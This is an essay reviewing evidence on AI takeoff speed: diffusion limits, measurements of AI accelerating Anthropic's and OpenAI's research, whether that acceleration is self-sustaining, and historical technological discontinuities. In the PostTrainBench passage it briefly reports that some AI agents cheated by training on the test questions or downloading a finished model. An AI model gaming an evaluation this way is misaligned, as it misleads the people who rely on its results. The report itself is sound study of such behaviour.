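Even superintelligent AI might not change the rest of the world quickly. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that many people who aren't very worried about AI expect human-level AI soon but think it will take a long time to transform the world. She proposes measuring takeoff by progress in physical technologies such as batteries, robots and spacecraft. Suppose AI could do all the intellectual work in these fields from 2028. Someone who expects a fast takeoff would predict many years of progress, at the earlier human pace, in each calendar year, while someone who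 thinks experiments and construction are the main constraints would predict only slightly more than one year of progress.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than AI's capabilities will. They call AI transformative and take the automation of AI research seriously, but do not assume that this automation leads to superintelligence. They also reject the idea that superintelligence would remove every obstacle to its use. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

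A hospital that takes two years to test a new system, change its procedures and train its staff will take just as long if AI invented the system in a week as if people invented it over a decade. Better AI might shorten some of this work, but patients, staff and regulators would still need time to decide whether to trust the system.

This argument applies much less to a takeoff inside an AI company, which can use a new model in its own research without waiting for hospitals or regulators. Kapoor and colleagues could therefore be right about the pace of change in most organisations even if AI research accelerates as fast as the AI Futures Project expects.

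## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Published estimates of how much AI speeds up AI development range from 1.1 times to 12 times, mostly because they measure different things. AI can speed up coding, and it can speed up research, which also needs ideas and experiments. Faster research can make models improve more each year, and that acceleration could become self-sustaining. But coding can get much faster while models improve only slightly faster, and neither gain shows that the acceleration will sustain itself. AP (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. That figure is an estimate of how fast its models' capabilities are growing, and Anthropic's staff report far larger gains in their own work.

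### Coding

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few percent before the company released Claude Code in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

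Some of the extra code is also work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic probably would not have spent four years of an engineer's time on those errors, so the fixes were probably worth less to it than four years of ordinary work.

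Thomas Kwa, in a note for METR (2026), estimated what eight times as much code implies for research. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps only with coding, and that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research. The answer could depend on σ, which here measures how well coding can replace other research work. Kwa's formula shows that it hardly does:

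| σ | Speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in research per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ×23 | 17% | ×2.7 |
| 1 | ×8 | 50% | ×2.8 |
| 2 | ×4.8 | 83% | ×2.9 |

If coding is a poor replacement for other work, researchers who can code faster spend more of their time on everything else, so AI would have to make coding 23 times as fast for them to write eight times as much code. A much smaller speed-up is enough if coding is a good replacement, because they then spend most of their time on it.

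The estimate is more sensitive to the quality of the code. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. If Claude's code is 1.8 times as long as a person's for the same function, the eightfold rise is really 4.4-fold and the research gain falls to 2.1. Researchers may also write more code because AI has made it fun. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, but some of his METR colleagues think he relies too much on a single measure.

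In that trial, run in early 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on real tasks by experienced open-source developers. The main result was that tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is weak evidence about current ones. In a follow-up, METR (2026) found some evidence of a speed-up and thought it likely that AI was helping developers more than it had a year earlier. It could not say how much, because it had cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

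The developers' mistaken belief still matters because much of the evidence from AI companies consists of staff estimates. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

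### Research tasks

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running models. Some researchers used as much as $23,000 worth of AI a day.

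The average is hard to interpret because researchers choose what to delegate. The rise from 23% to 46% understates progress if they gave agents harder tasks as the models improved, but overstates it if they learned which tasks suit agents. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reported that its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but that overall progress would probably not increase as much because research has many possible bottlenecks.

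In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much experimental compute as the best human expert to reach the same score. Sherburn and Oliver Jaffe define a researcher who needs half the compute as having twice the taste. They recruited 24 experts, at least two for each of the eight problems, and used the best expert attempt on each problem as the baseline. They tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, and have kept the problems private so that developers cannot train on them.

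An advantage of 2.3 in taste therefore works like having 2.3 times as much compute for experiments. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort, as in Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, total research effort would rise by about 75%. With an advantage of 1.15, the bottom of the 95% interval, it would rise by only about 10%. Both figures assume that AI chooses all of a company's experiments and does as well as it did on the test. TasteVal gives the model its research problem, so it does not test whether AI can choose problems worth studying.

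*PostTrainBench* (2026) tests a longer piece of AI development. An agent gets a small language model that has finished only the first stage of training, and has ten hours on one high-end chip to improve its score on a given benchmark. The agent can search the web, collect data and run experiments. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for versions whose training was finished by the small models' developers. Agents sometimes beat the developers' versions on narrow tasks. GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised one Google model to 89% on a test of using software functions, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Some agents cheated, for example by training on the test questions or downloading a finished model.

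Companies have released much stronger models since then, so the average score is out of date. The comparison was also uneven, because the companies had far more time and compute but were training their models for general use.

### Capability growth at Anthropic

Better research should eventually make models improve faster. METR looked for this effect at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, who held about 15 interviews. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training, compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. It did not ask to test the unreleased models itself.

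Its main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR dated each model from when most Anthropic employees could use it, which put released and unreleased models on the same timeline. Scores rose by about 15 points a year from March 2024 to October 2025, and by about 29 points a year after that, nearly twice the earlier rate.

| Estimate | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
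|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times |

The 95% interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from changing assumptions, such as how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth. Alternatively, its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case including the others could hide some real acceleration.

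Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times. They also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. On those figures, AI's help adds about 11 of the 29 points a year.

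The staff METR interviewed disagreed about the cause. One said researchers used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

The result was larger than many forecasters expected. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In METR's pilot survey, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median for superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, was 8%.

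### Did extra training compute cause it?

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's figures for training compute and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. By a rough calculation, if each tenfold increase in training compute adds 15 index points, fivefold annual growth accounts for 10.5 of the original 15 points a year. If the other 4.5 points stayed the same, compute would have to add 24.5 points a year to raise the total to 29, which would require more than 40-fold growth every year. METR would be very unlikely to miss growth that large in Anthropic's figures.

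A single unusually large training run is harder to rule out as an explanation. Anthropic introduced a larger family of models, Mythos, in early 2026. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos, together with growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits the data quite well, but a jump alone fits badly. Mowshowitz points out that unreleased models have kept improving faster than the old rate, although someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once and then continued at that rate.

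METR's conclusion also covers only training compute, but more compute for experiments could have sped up research too. Anthropic's contract with METR included a check on how the company allocates its compute, but Anthropic withdrew the check partway through, according to a Korean summary, *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026).

### Reasoning models as a rival explanation

Capability growth had already sped up once, before AI agents could do much research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures: Epoch's own capabilities index, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data for each measure and tested how well they predicted the next six months.

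On every measure except WeirdML, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as earlier models. WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows models only five attempts and no outside tools. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The measures that showed acceleration mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

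The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2026), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, argues that Anthropic's acceleration could be a later instance of the one OpenAI had already gone through. The industry's best scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, almost entirely because of OpenAI's models. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models didn't roughly double until late 2025. If AI's help with research had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the leading models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company appears to have sped up once. Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning could explain both changes.

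Industry totals can mislead in a similar way. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share rose. This could happen even if neither company's growth rate changed.

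The late arrival of reasoning models fits METR's view that factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025. It would also help explain the lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers, since much of the industry had already sped up by then. METR thinks AI's help has since become the main cause, but Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons. The public evidence is therefore much stronger for an acceleration than for AI as its cause.

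More data would help separate the two explanations. A change in training methods should produce one lasting increase in the rate of improvement, whereas growing help from AI should keep raising it. dprkay suspects that Anthropic's rate was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached twice the old one only recently, which would favour the explanation that AI is helping. A year of scores is too little data to be confident of this. When Anthropic did a similar analysis in April, moving the assumed start of the acceleration from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 raised the estimate from 1.9 times to 4.3 times.

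### How much faster must researchers be working?

If AI has doubled the rate at which capability grows, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra estimates how much by working backwards from METR's result. Some progress comes from larger training runs, whose growth has not sped up, so progress in algorithms must have become two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour must have increased by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, so Cotra roughly estimates that labour must have increased tenfold by now.

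This is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, but the agreement only weakly supports either number. If labour accounts for only a third of research effort, the required increase is the cube of the speed-up, or 8 to 27 times, even before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find.

Kwa's estimate of a 2.8-fold gain per researcher leads to a lower figure. If labour and compute are equally important, algorithms improve about 1.7 times as fast. If algorithms also provide half of all progress, capability grows about 1.3 times as fast, near the low end of METR's range. The estimate is for the second quarter of 2026 and counts only help with coding, so the gain by October could have been considerably larger.

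### Is the acceleration self-sustaining?

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects capability to grow at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has crossed it. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold based on the progress it expects, not on what it had observed from current models.

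Crossing that threshold does not mean the acceleration is self-sustaining. Suppose every 1% improvement in algorithms lets AI do enough extra research to produce another 0.5%, which leads to another 0.25%, and so on. The total is 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + ..., which adds up to 2%. AI's help would double the rate of progress in algorithms, but progress would still slow if the number of people and chips stopped growing. Progress becomes self-sustaining only when each 1% leads to at least another 1%, because the sum then has no limit.

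METR's estimate covers capability as a whole. If training compute supplied half of the earlier progress and still adds as much each year, algorithms must now be improving three times as fast as before for overall progress to be twice as fast. Each 1% improvement in algorithms would then lead to about another 0.67%. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace gives about 0.4% to 0.8%, all below the threshold. The calculation assumes that AI caused the whole acceleration and that progress has settled at its new rate. But a new model takes months to produce, so the full effect of a stronger loop might not be visible yet.

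The staff polls also suggest that Anthropic has not reached the threshold. The average estimate of 12 in October was three times the median estimate in March, while AECI scores rose by about 17 points. That is a gain of roughly 6% per point, less than half the 15% in Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation. But the comparison is very uncertain because the two polls had different questions and respondents.

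METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this conclusion, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. The report describes one researcher's preferred explanation for the acceleration only as a factor other than AI, with the details redacted. Brinsa quotes METR's view that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

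The August risk report shows how much difference access to the private version can make. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned of this in November, almost four months later.

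## What do past cases of rapid change suggest about takeoff speed?

METR's data on Anthropic cover less than three years, too short a period to show where an acceleration leads. Older technologies have much longer records, some of which include sudden jumps. Forecasters can use those jumps to judge how likely AI is to make a similar jump. They are less useful for judging whether AI could keep speeding up by improving itself, because few of those technologies helped to build their successors. The closest parallel to that kind of feedback is the growth of the human population and economy over thousands of years.

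### Measuring a jump in years

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, searches the history of technology for discontinuities, or jumps far ahead of an earlier trend. Katja Grace and three colleagues at the group did much of the work over the next five years. They studied 38 trends, such as the height of the tallest building and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. They measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate.

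The arithmetic is simplest for superconductors, materials that carry electricity with no resistance below a certain temperature. The first, discovered in 1911, worked only below 4.2 kelvin, about four degrees above absolute zero. By 1986 the record had reached 35 kelvin, an average gain of 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987 physicists found a material that worked at 93 kelvin. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* calculates the size of the jump as

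(93 − 35) / 0.41 − 1 ≈ 140 years

The division gives the time the progress would have taken under the old trend, and the subtraction removes the one year that actually passed. A technology that makes no progress for a century and then a century's worth at once therefore has no discontinuity by this measure. For trends that grow by a steady percentage, the researchers compared percentage gains instead.

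They also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning a clear break with an established trend. A new record in sparse or erratic data may land far from the best-fitting line without being surprising.

| Size of jump | All jumps | Robust jumps |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 years | 88 | 20 |
| More than 100 years | 39 | 14 |

The second row is part of the first. Ten events produced the 14 largest robust jumps, because one event can break several trends.

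After 1987 the superconductor record rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, 14 times as fast as before. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) counted 15 trends whose rate of progress had changed sharply like this, and in 14 of them a sharp change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI capability would be a warning of faster progress.

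### What caused the largest jumps

Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, or more than 3,000 years with other reasonable choices of trend. The jump was so large mainly because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, and no fuel releases an amount in between. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) distinguishes this jump from the start of a chain reaction, which is the part of nuclear history that Yudkowsky compares to AI.

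Spending on nuclear weapons also rose quickly. In about 1939, most physicists came to believe that such weapons were plausible, and within a few years the United States had spent $23 billion (in 2018 dollars) on them. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that the large potential payoff may have attracted this spending, since a small yearly budget would have achieved nothing. AI companies, by contrast, can sell each modest improvement as they make it.

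The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic produced a jump for a different reason. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in about 16 hours, at roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner. The record speed for carrying a military payload across the ocean jumped by the equivalent of 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for 16 years, but none had been able to fly far enough to set an Atlantic record. Once they could cross the ocean, all those gains in speed showed up in the record at once. Long-range missiles repeated the pattern in 1957, with a jump of about 500 years. Grace points out that someone following the speed and range of rockets could have predicted it.

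The transatlantic telegraph of 1858 replaced a ship's journey of more than a week with an electrical signal. For a 140-character message, the gain in speed equaled 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate. Telegraphs already worked on land, so the hard part was laying a cable across the ocean. The cable took 16 hours to send one 98-word message, so a ship was still faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

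None of these cases looks much like recursive self-improvement. A nuclear bomb cannot do physics research, and Alcock and Brown's aeroplane did not help anyone design the next one. The cases do show that a new source of energy or a missing last component can produce a large jump without any feedback.

### How common are such jumps?

Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) had a large robust jump. That figure is too high to use as a base rate for technology in general, because the researchers were looking for jumps. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they collected about ninety suggestions, partly by offering a reward, and favoured those that looked promising and had usable data. Searching harder also raised the count. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, written earlier in the project, lists only about five verified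 jumps of more than ten years' progress.

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a general list on Wikipedia. Sempere judged that 12 of them (24%) had made a big jump, and guessed that a third of those, or 8% of the full list, would pass AI Impacts' strictest test. These judgments were quick and based mostly on encyclopaedia articles. A commenter who had worked on the AI Impacts study replied that a field as broad as AI contains many technologies and so has more chances to jump. On that view, a rate of 42% might be more suitable, though it comes from only seven cases.

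The two studies agree more closely on the yearly rate. Both give about one large robust jump per thousand years for a typical trend, which is a 2% chance in twenty years. But AI progress has many measures, and if 50 of them were independent, there would be a 63% chance of at least one jumping in twenty years. Forecasters should therefore expect surprising jumps on some AI benchmarks but consider a jump in general ability much less likely.

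The number of jumps also depends on what is measured. Grace found an average of 4.6 jumps in each trend that tracked a product feature, such as ship size, and 0.7 in each of the others. Six trends that came closer to measuring what a product was for, such as how much cotton a worker could clean in a day, had two jumps in total, neither worth more than a century of progress. Even nuclear weapons made no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 prices, one early bomb cost about $17,000 to make per ton of TNT equivalent, while TNT itself had cost about $10,000 a ton.

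Whether a change counts as a jump can also depend on the assumed shape of the earlier trend. In 1858 the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel launched the *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If ship size is assumed to have been growing exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend. But the size of British warships had been growing along a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, here the late 1860s, and by that trend the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. The hyperbolic growth did not continue. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for another four decades.

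### Chess and Go

Chess programs improved steadily for decades. AI Impacts tracked the rating of the best program on a long-running Swedish list from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. The rating in 2008 stands out, though it was only four years ahead of the trend. The change still seemed sudden to people, because the world champion Garry Kasparov beat IBM's Deep Blue in 1996 and lost to it in 1997.

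Progress in Go looks much more abrupt. In October 2015 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, and five months later it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, rated it against the strongest earlier programs:

| Program | Graphics chips used | Rating |
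|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone, the best earlier program | none | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo on one machine | 8 | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo on many machines | 176 | 3,140 |

AlphaGo's lead of about 1,200 points corresponds to odds of about 1,000 to 1. Hardware used during play explains only a small part of that lead. Using 22 times as many graphics chips added 250 points, or about 56 for each doubling. At that rate, AlphaGo would have needed more than 100,000 times as much hardware to gain the other 960 points. An older program might have gained more from each doubling, but hardly enough to close the gap.

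Training AlphaGo, however, took far more computation than training earlier Go programs, many of which were the work of small teams or single enthusiasts. Its neural networks learned from millions of positions, on 50 graphics chips over several weeks. A commenter on Sempere's post attributes AlphaGo's jump to this sudden rise in investment. Investment was probably only part of the cause, since a large budget and the new method would each have achieved much less without the other. According to *Discontinuous Progress*, AI Impacts considered Go ratings adjusted for hardware a particularly important case to examine, but Go is not among its published case studies.

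A surprise rise in investment is less likely in AI as a whole. AI companies already invest nearly $1 trillion a year in infrastructure, so nobody could suddenly multiply the field's budget by a hundred. A company could still do so in an area that has been neglected, as Go had been.

In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned entirely by playing against itself. This was a feedback loop, because each stronger version produced better games to learn from. Within three days it could win 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. Its rating rose quickly at first and then began to level off.

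### Mathematics in 2026

Within months, AI went from a curiosity in mathematics to the main source of famous results. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months. That was more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four.

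AI Impacts' method gives a rough size for this jump. Fewer than 32 solutions appeared in 34 years, so at that average rate, 32 solutions represent at least 34 years of progress, and the jump is at least 33 years. At the record year's rate, they represent eight years of progress, and the jump falls below the ten-year mark.

The largest batch came on 6 October, when OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 of the about 4,000 problems it had given the model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. The model therefore fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. Each result took about three hours of computing on average, at a very rough cost of $100 to $1,000. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day.

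#### A jump in ability or a threshold?

Other measures show a steady climb to this point. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024. In July 2025, several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) calls this the tipping point. By the end of 2025, AI systems were solving problems that Epoch AI's contributors had written for top experts.

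Solutions to open problems followed, only a few at first. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, and one large effort using computer-checked proofs solved 9 of 353 that were still open, according to MICDE's *Scientific Challenge Atlas*. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved his 1946 conjecture about unit distances. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* describes a flood of results after that. In August OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems, found using about $2,000 of computing in total, as Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

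The number of open problems solved by AI would rise sharply even if its ability grew at a constant rate. Famous open problems are ones that people have failed to solve, so almost none are easy for the best mathematicians. A model solves almost none of them until it passes that level, just as aeroplanes set no Atlantic records until they could cross the ocean. Suppose the difficulty of 4,000 open problems follows a bell curve, and ability rises by 0.9 standard deviations every six months. A model that starts 3.1 standard deviations below the average problem solves 4 of them, and the next three models solve 56, 387 and 1,378.

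Success rates alone can't confirm this picture, because they depend on which problems a company chooses. A commenter at Understanding AI guessed that the August model had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried. Leech and colleagues mention an earlier OpenAI announcement with a rate of 45%, far above October's. Counts of solved problems can also mislead, because they may include old solutions. The website that tracks Erdős's problems changed 111 from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier.

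On balance, the surge looks more like fast growth crossing a threshold than a jump in ability. That growth had itself sped up, since Epoch AI's index of mathematics benchmarks rose faster after reasoning models arrived. But nobody has measured the difficulty of open problems on a continuous scale, so a smaller jump in 2026 could have gone undetected.

Some of the surge may also come from a backlog of problems that AI can clear only once. The mathematician Roman Sauer, quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised a technique of his own in the solutions to two problems that had almost nothing in common. He had known that the technique worked in unexpected places, but had not tried it on either problem. If many problems could be solved by known methods that nobody had tried on them, the pace may fall once AI has solved those. The results did not come mainly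 from searching for counterexamples, however. Counterexamples made up 21% of OpenAI's results, and djbinder found that, on the 300 most-discussed problems, they made up a slightly smaller share of AI results than of earlier human ones.

New theorems can also help to prove others. In October the model proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in part of the region where mathematicians had been unable to rule them out. Four other papers in the same release cite that result. Two more of the new papers are needed for the proof of another famous result, on whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis itself. Using new theorems to prove others is a feedback loop within mathematics. It would become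 recursive self-improvement only if the theorems led to better AI, and there is little sign of that so far.

The steady climb did not give mathematicians much warning. Tim Santens, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, had thought of October's result on the zeta function as "complete science fiction". A commenter on Sempere's post argued more generally that technological change is still sudden for most people if only a few specialists watch a number rise smoothly, without knowing what it will lead to. An AI takeoff could be smooth on every index and still leave governments little time to react.

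### From apes to humans

A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's and has the same main parts. The two lineages split roughly six or seven million years ago, a short time in evolution, yet only humans have built cities and spacecraft. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky uses this history as evidence about the returns to improving a mind. Natural selection worked on our ancestors at a fairly steady pace, and later improvements did not take vastly longer than earlier ones. If small changes to a brain can have such large effects, a few more improvements to an AI system might take it from useless to dominant with little warning.

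Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, not for science or technology. People are also better than chimpanzees at many of the tasks this requires, but by a much smaller margin than at technology. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at technology could therefore remain unused for millions of years. When the rewards for learning from others and making tools increased, evolution could make those changes quickly. AI developers have been trying to make useful systems all along, so they should find the simple improvements early, and usefulness should rise more smoothly.

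The timing of human history supports part of this reply. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago, among people whose brains were much like those of earlier foragers. Much of our advantage over other apes therefore comes from knowledge accumulated over many generations, not directly from better brains. Yudkowsky's side can answer that the ability to accumulate knowledge was itself the small biological change, and that it made previously impossible growth possible.

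Language models offer a rough check on the argument from brain size. Tripling a model's parameters, with a matching increase in data, adds roughly a year's worth of recent progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Developers have done this several times since GPT-3, and no single tripling has produced a gap in ability like the one between chimpanzees and people. Tripling a system's size evidently does not always transform its abilities, though parameters are only loosely comparable to brain size.

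Christiano's argument is strongest for abilities that developers can measure and sell, and weaker for those they cannot easily train, such as judging which research ideas are worth pursuing. If that ability arrives as a side effect, it could appear as abruptly as technology did in our ancestors. Evolution also only partly resembles a feedback loop. Better tools may have provided the food for larger brains, which could then make better tools, but each round took many generations.

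### Thousands of years of economic growth

The growth of the world's population and economy is the best historical parallel to AI that improves AI. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer explained it with two assumptions. More people have more ideas, so technology improves faster when the population is larger. For most of history, better technology then allowed more people to survive instead of making each person richer. Together they give

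growth rate of population ∝ population

This is Ord's equation with s equal to 2, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the population reaches infinity at a finite date. Kremer tested the relationship on population estimates going back to one million BC and found that annual growth was roughly half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people.

Kremer also had evidence that did not depend on those estimates. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut off the peoples of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from Eurasia and Africa and from one another. When European explorers reconnected them thousands of years later, the places that had started with more land and people generally had more advanced technology.

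Robin Hanson, another economist, fitted a different pattern in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). In his version, growth is steady for long periods and then switches to a much faster rate:

| Growth mode | Time for world output to double | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |

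The industrial mode has not fully taken over, so the last doubling time is the one Hanson's curve is approaching, not the current one. World output now takes more than twenty years to double. If another switch raised growth by a similar factor, output would double every nine to sixteen days. Hanson called this only a weak suggestion, and it extrapolates from just two switches.

David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, returned to a single accelerating curve in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), fitting it to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. He allowed for random shocks, so a war or a lucky invention could move growth off the curve for a while. In the fitted model, output reaches infinity at a median date of 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than a century of fairly steady growth suggests, rather than as a literal forecast,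 since nothing physical can become infinite.

All three studies depend on poor early data. Researchers usually estimate early output by multiplying a rough population figure by an assumed income near the minimum for survival. Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that such data cannot show whether growth accelerated smoothly before the Industrial Revolution. If it did not, the Industrial Revolution may have been a one-time change rather than part of a continuing acceleration. Even with good data, whether the change looks sudden would depend on the timescale. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* points out that the Industrial Revolution is part of a continuous curve over 10,000 years, but looks like an explosion to anyone thinking in millennia.

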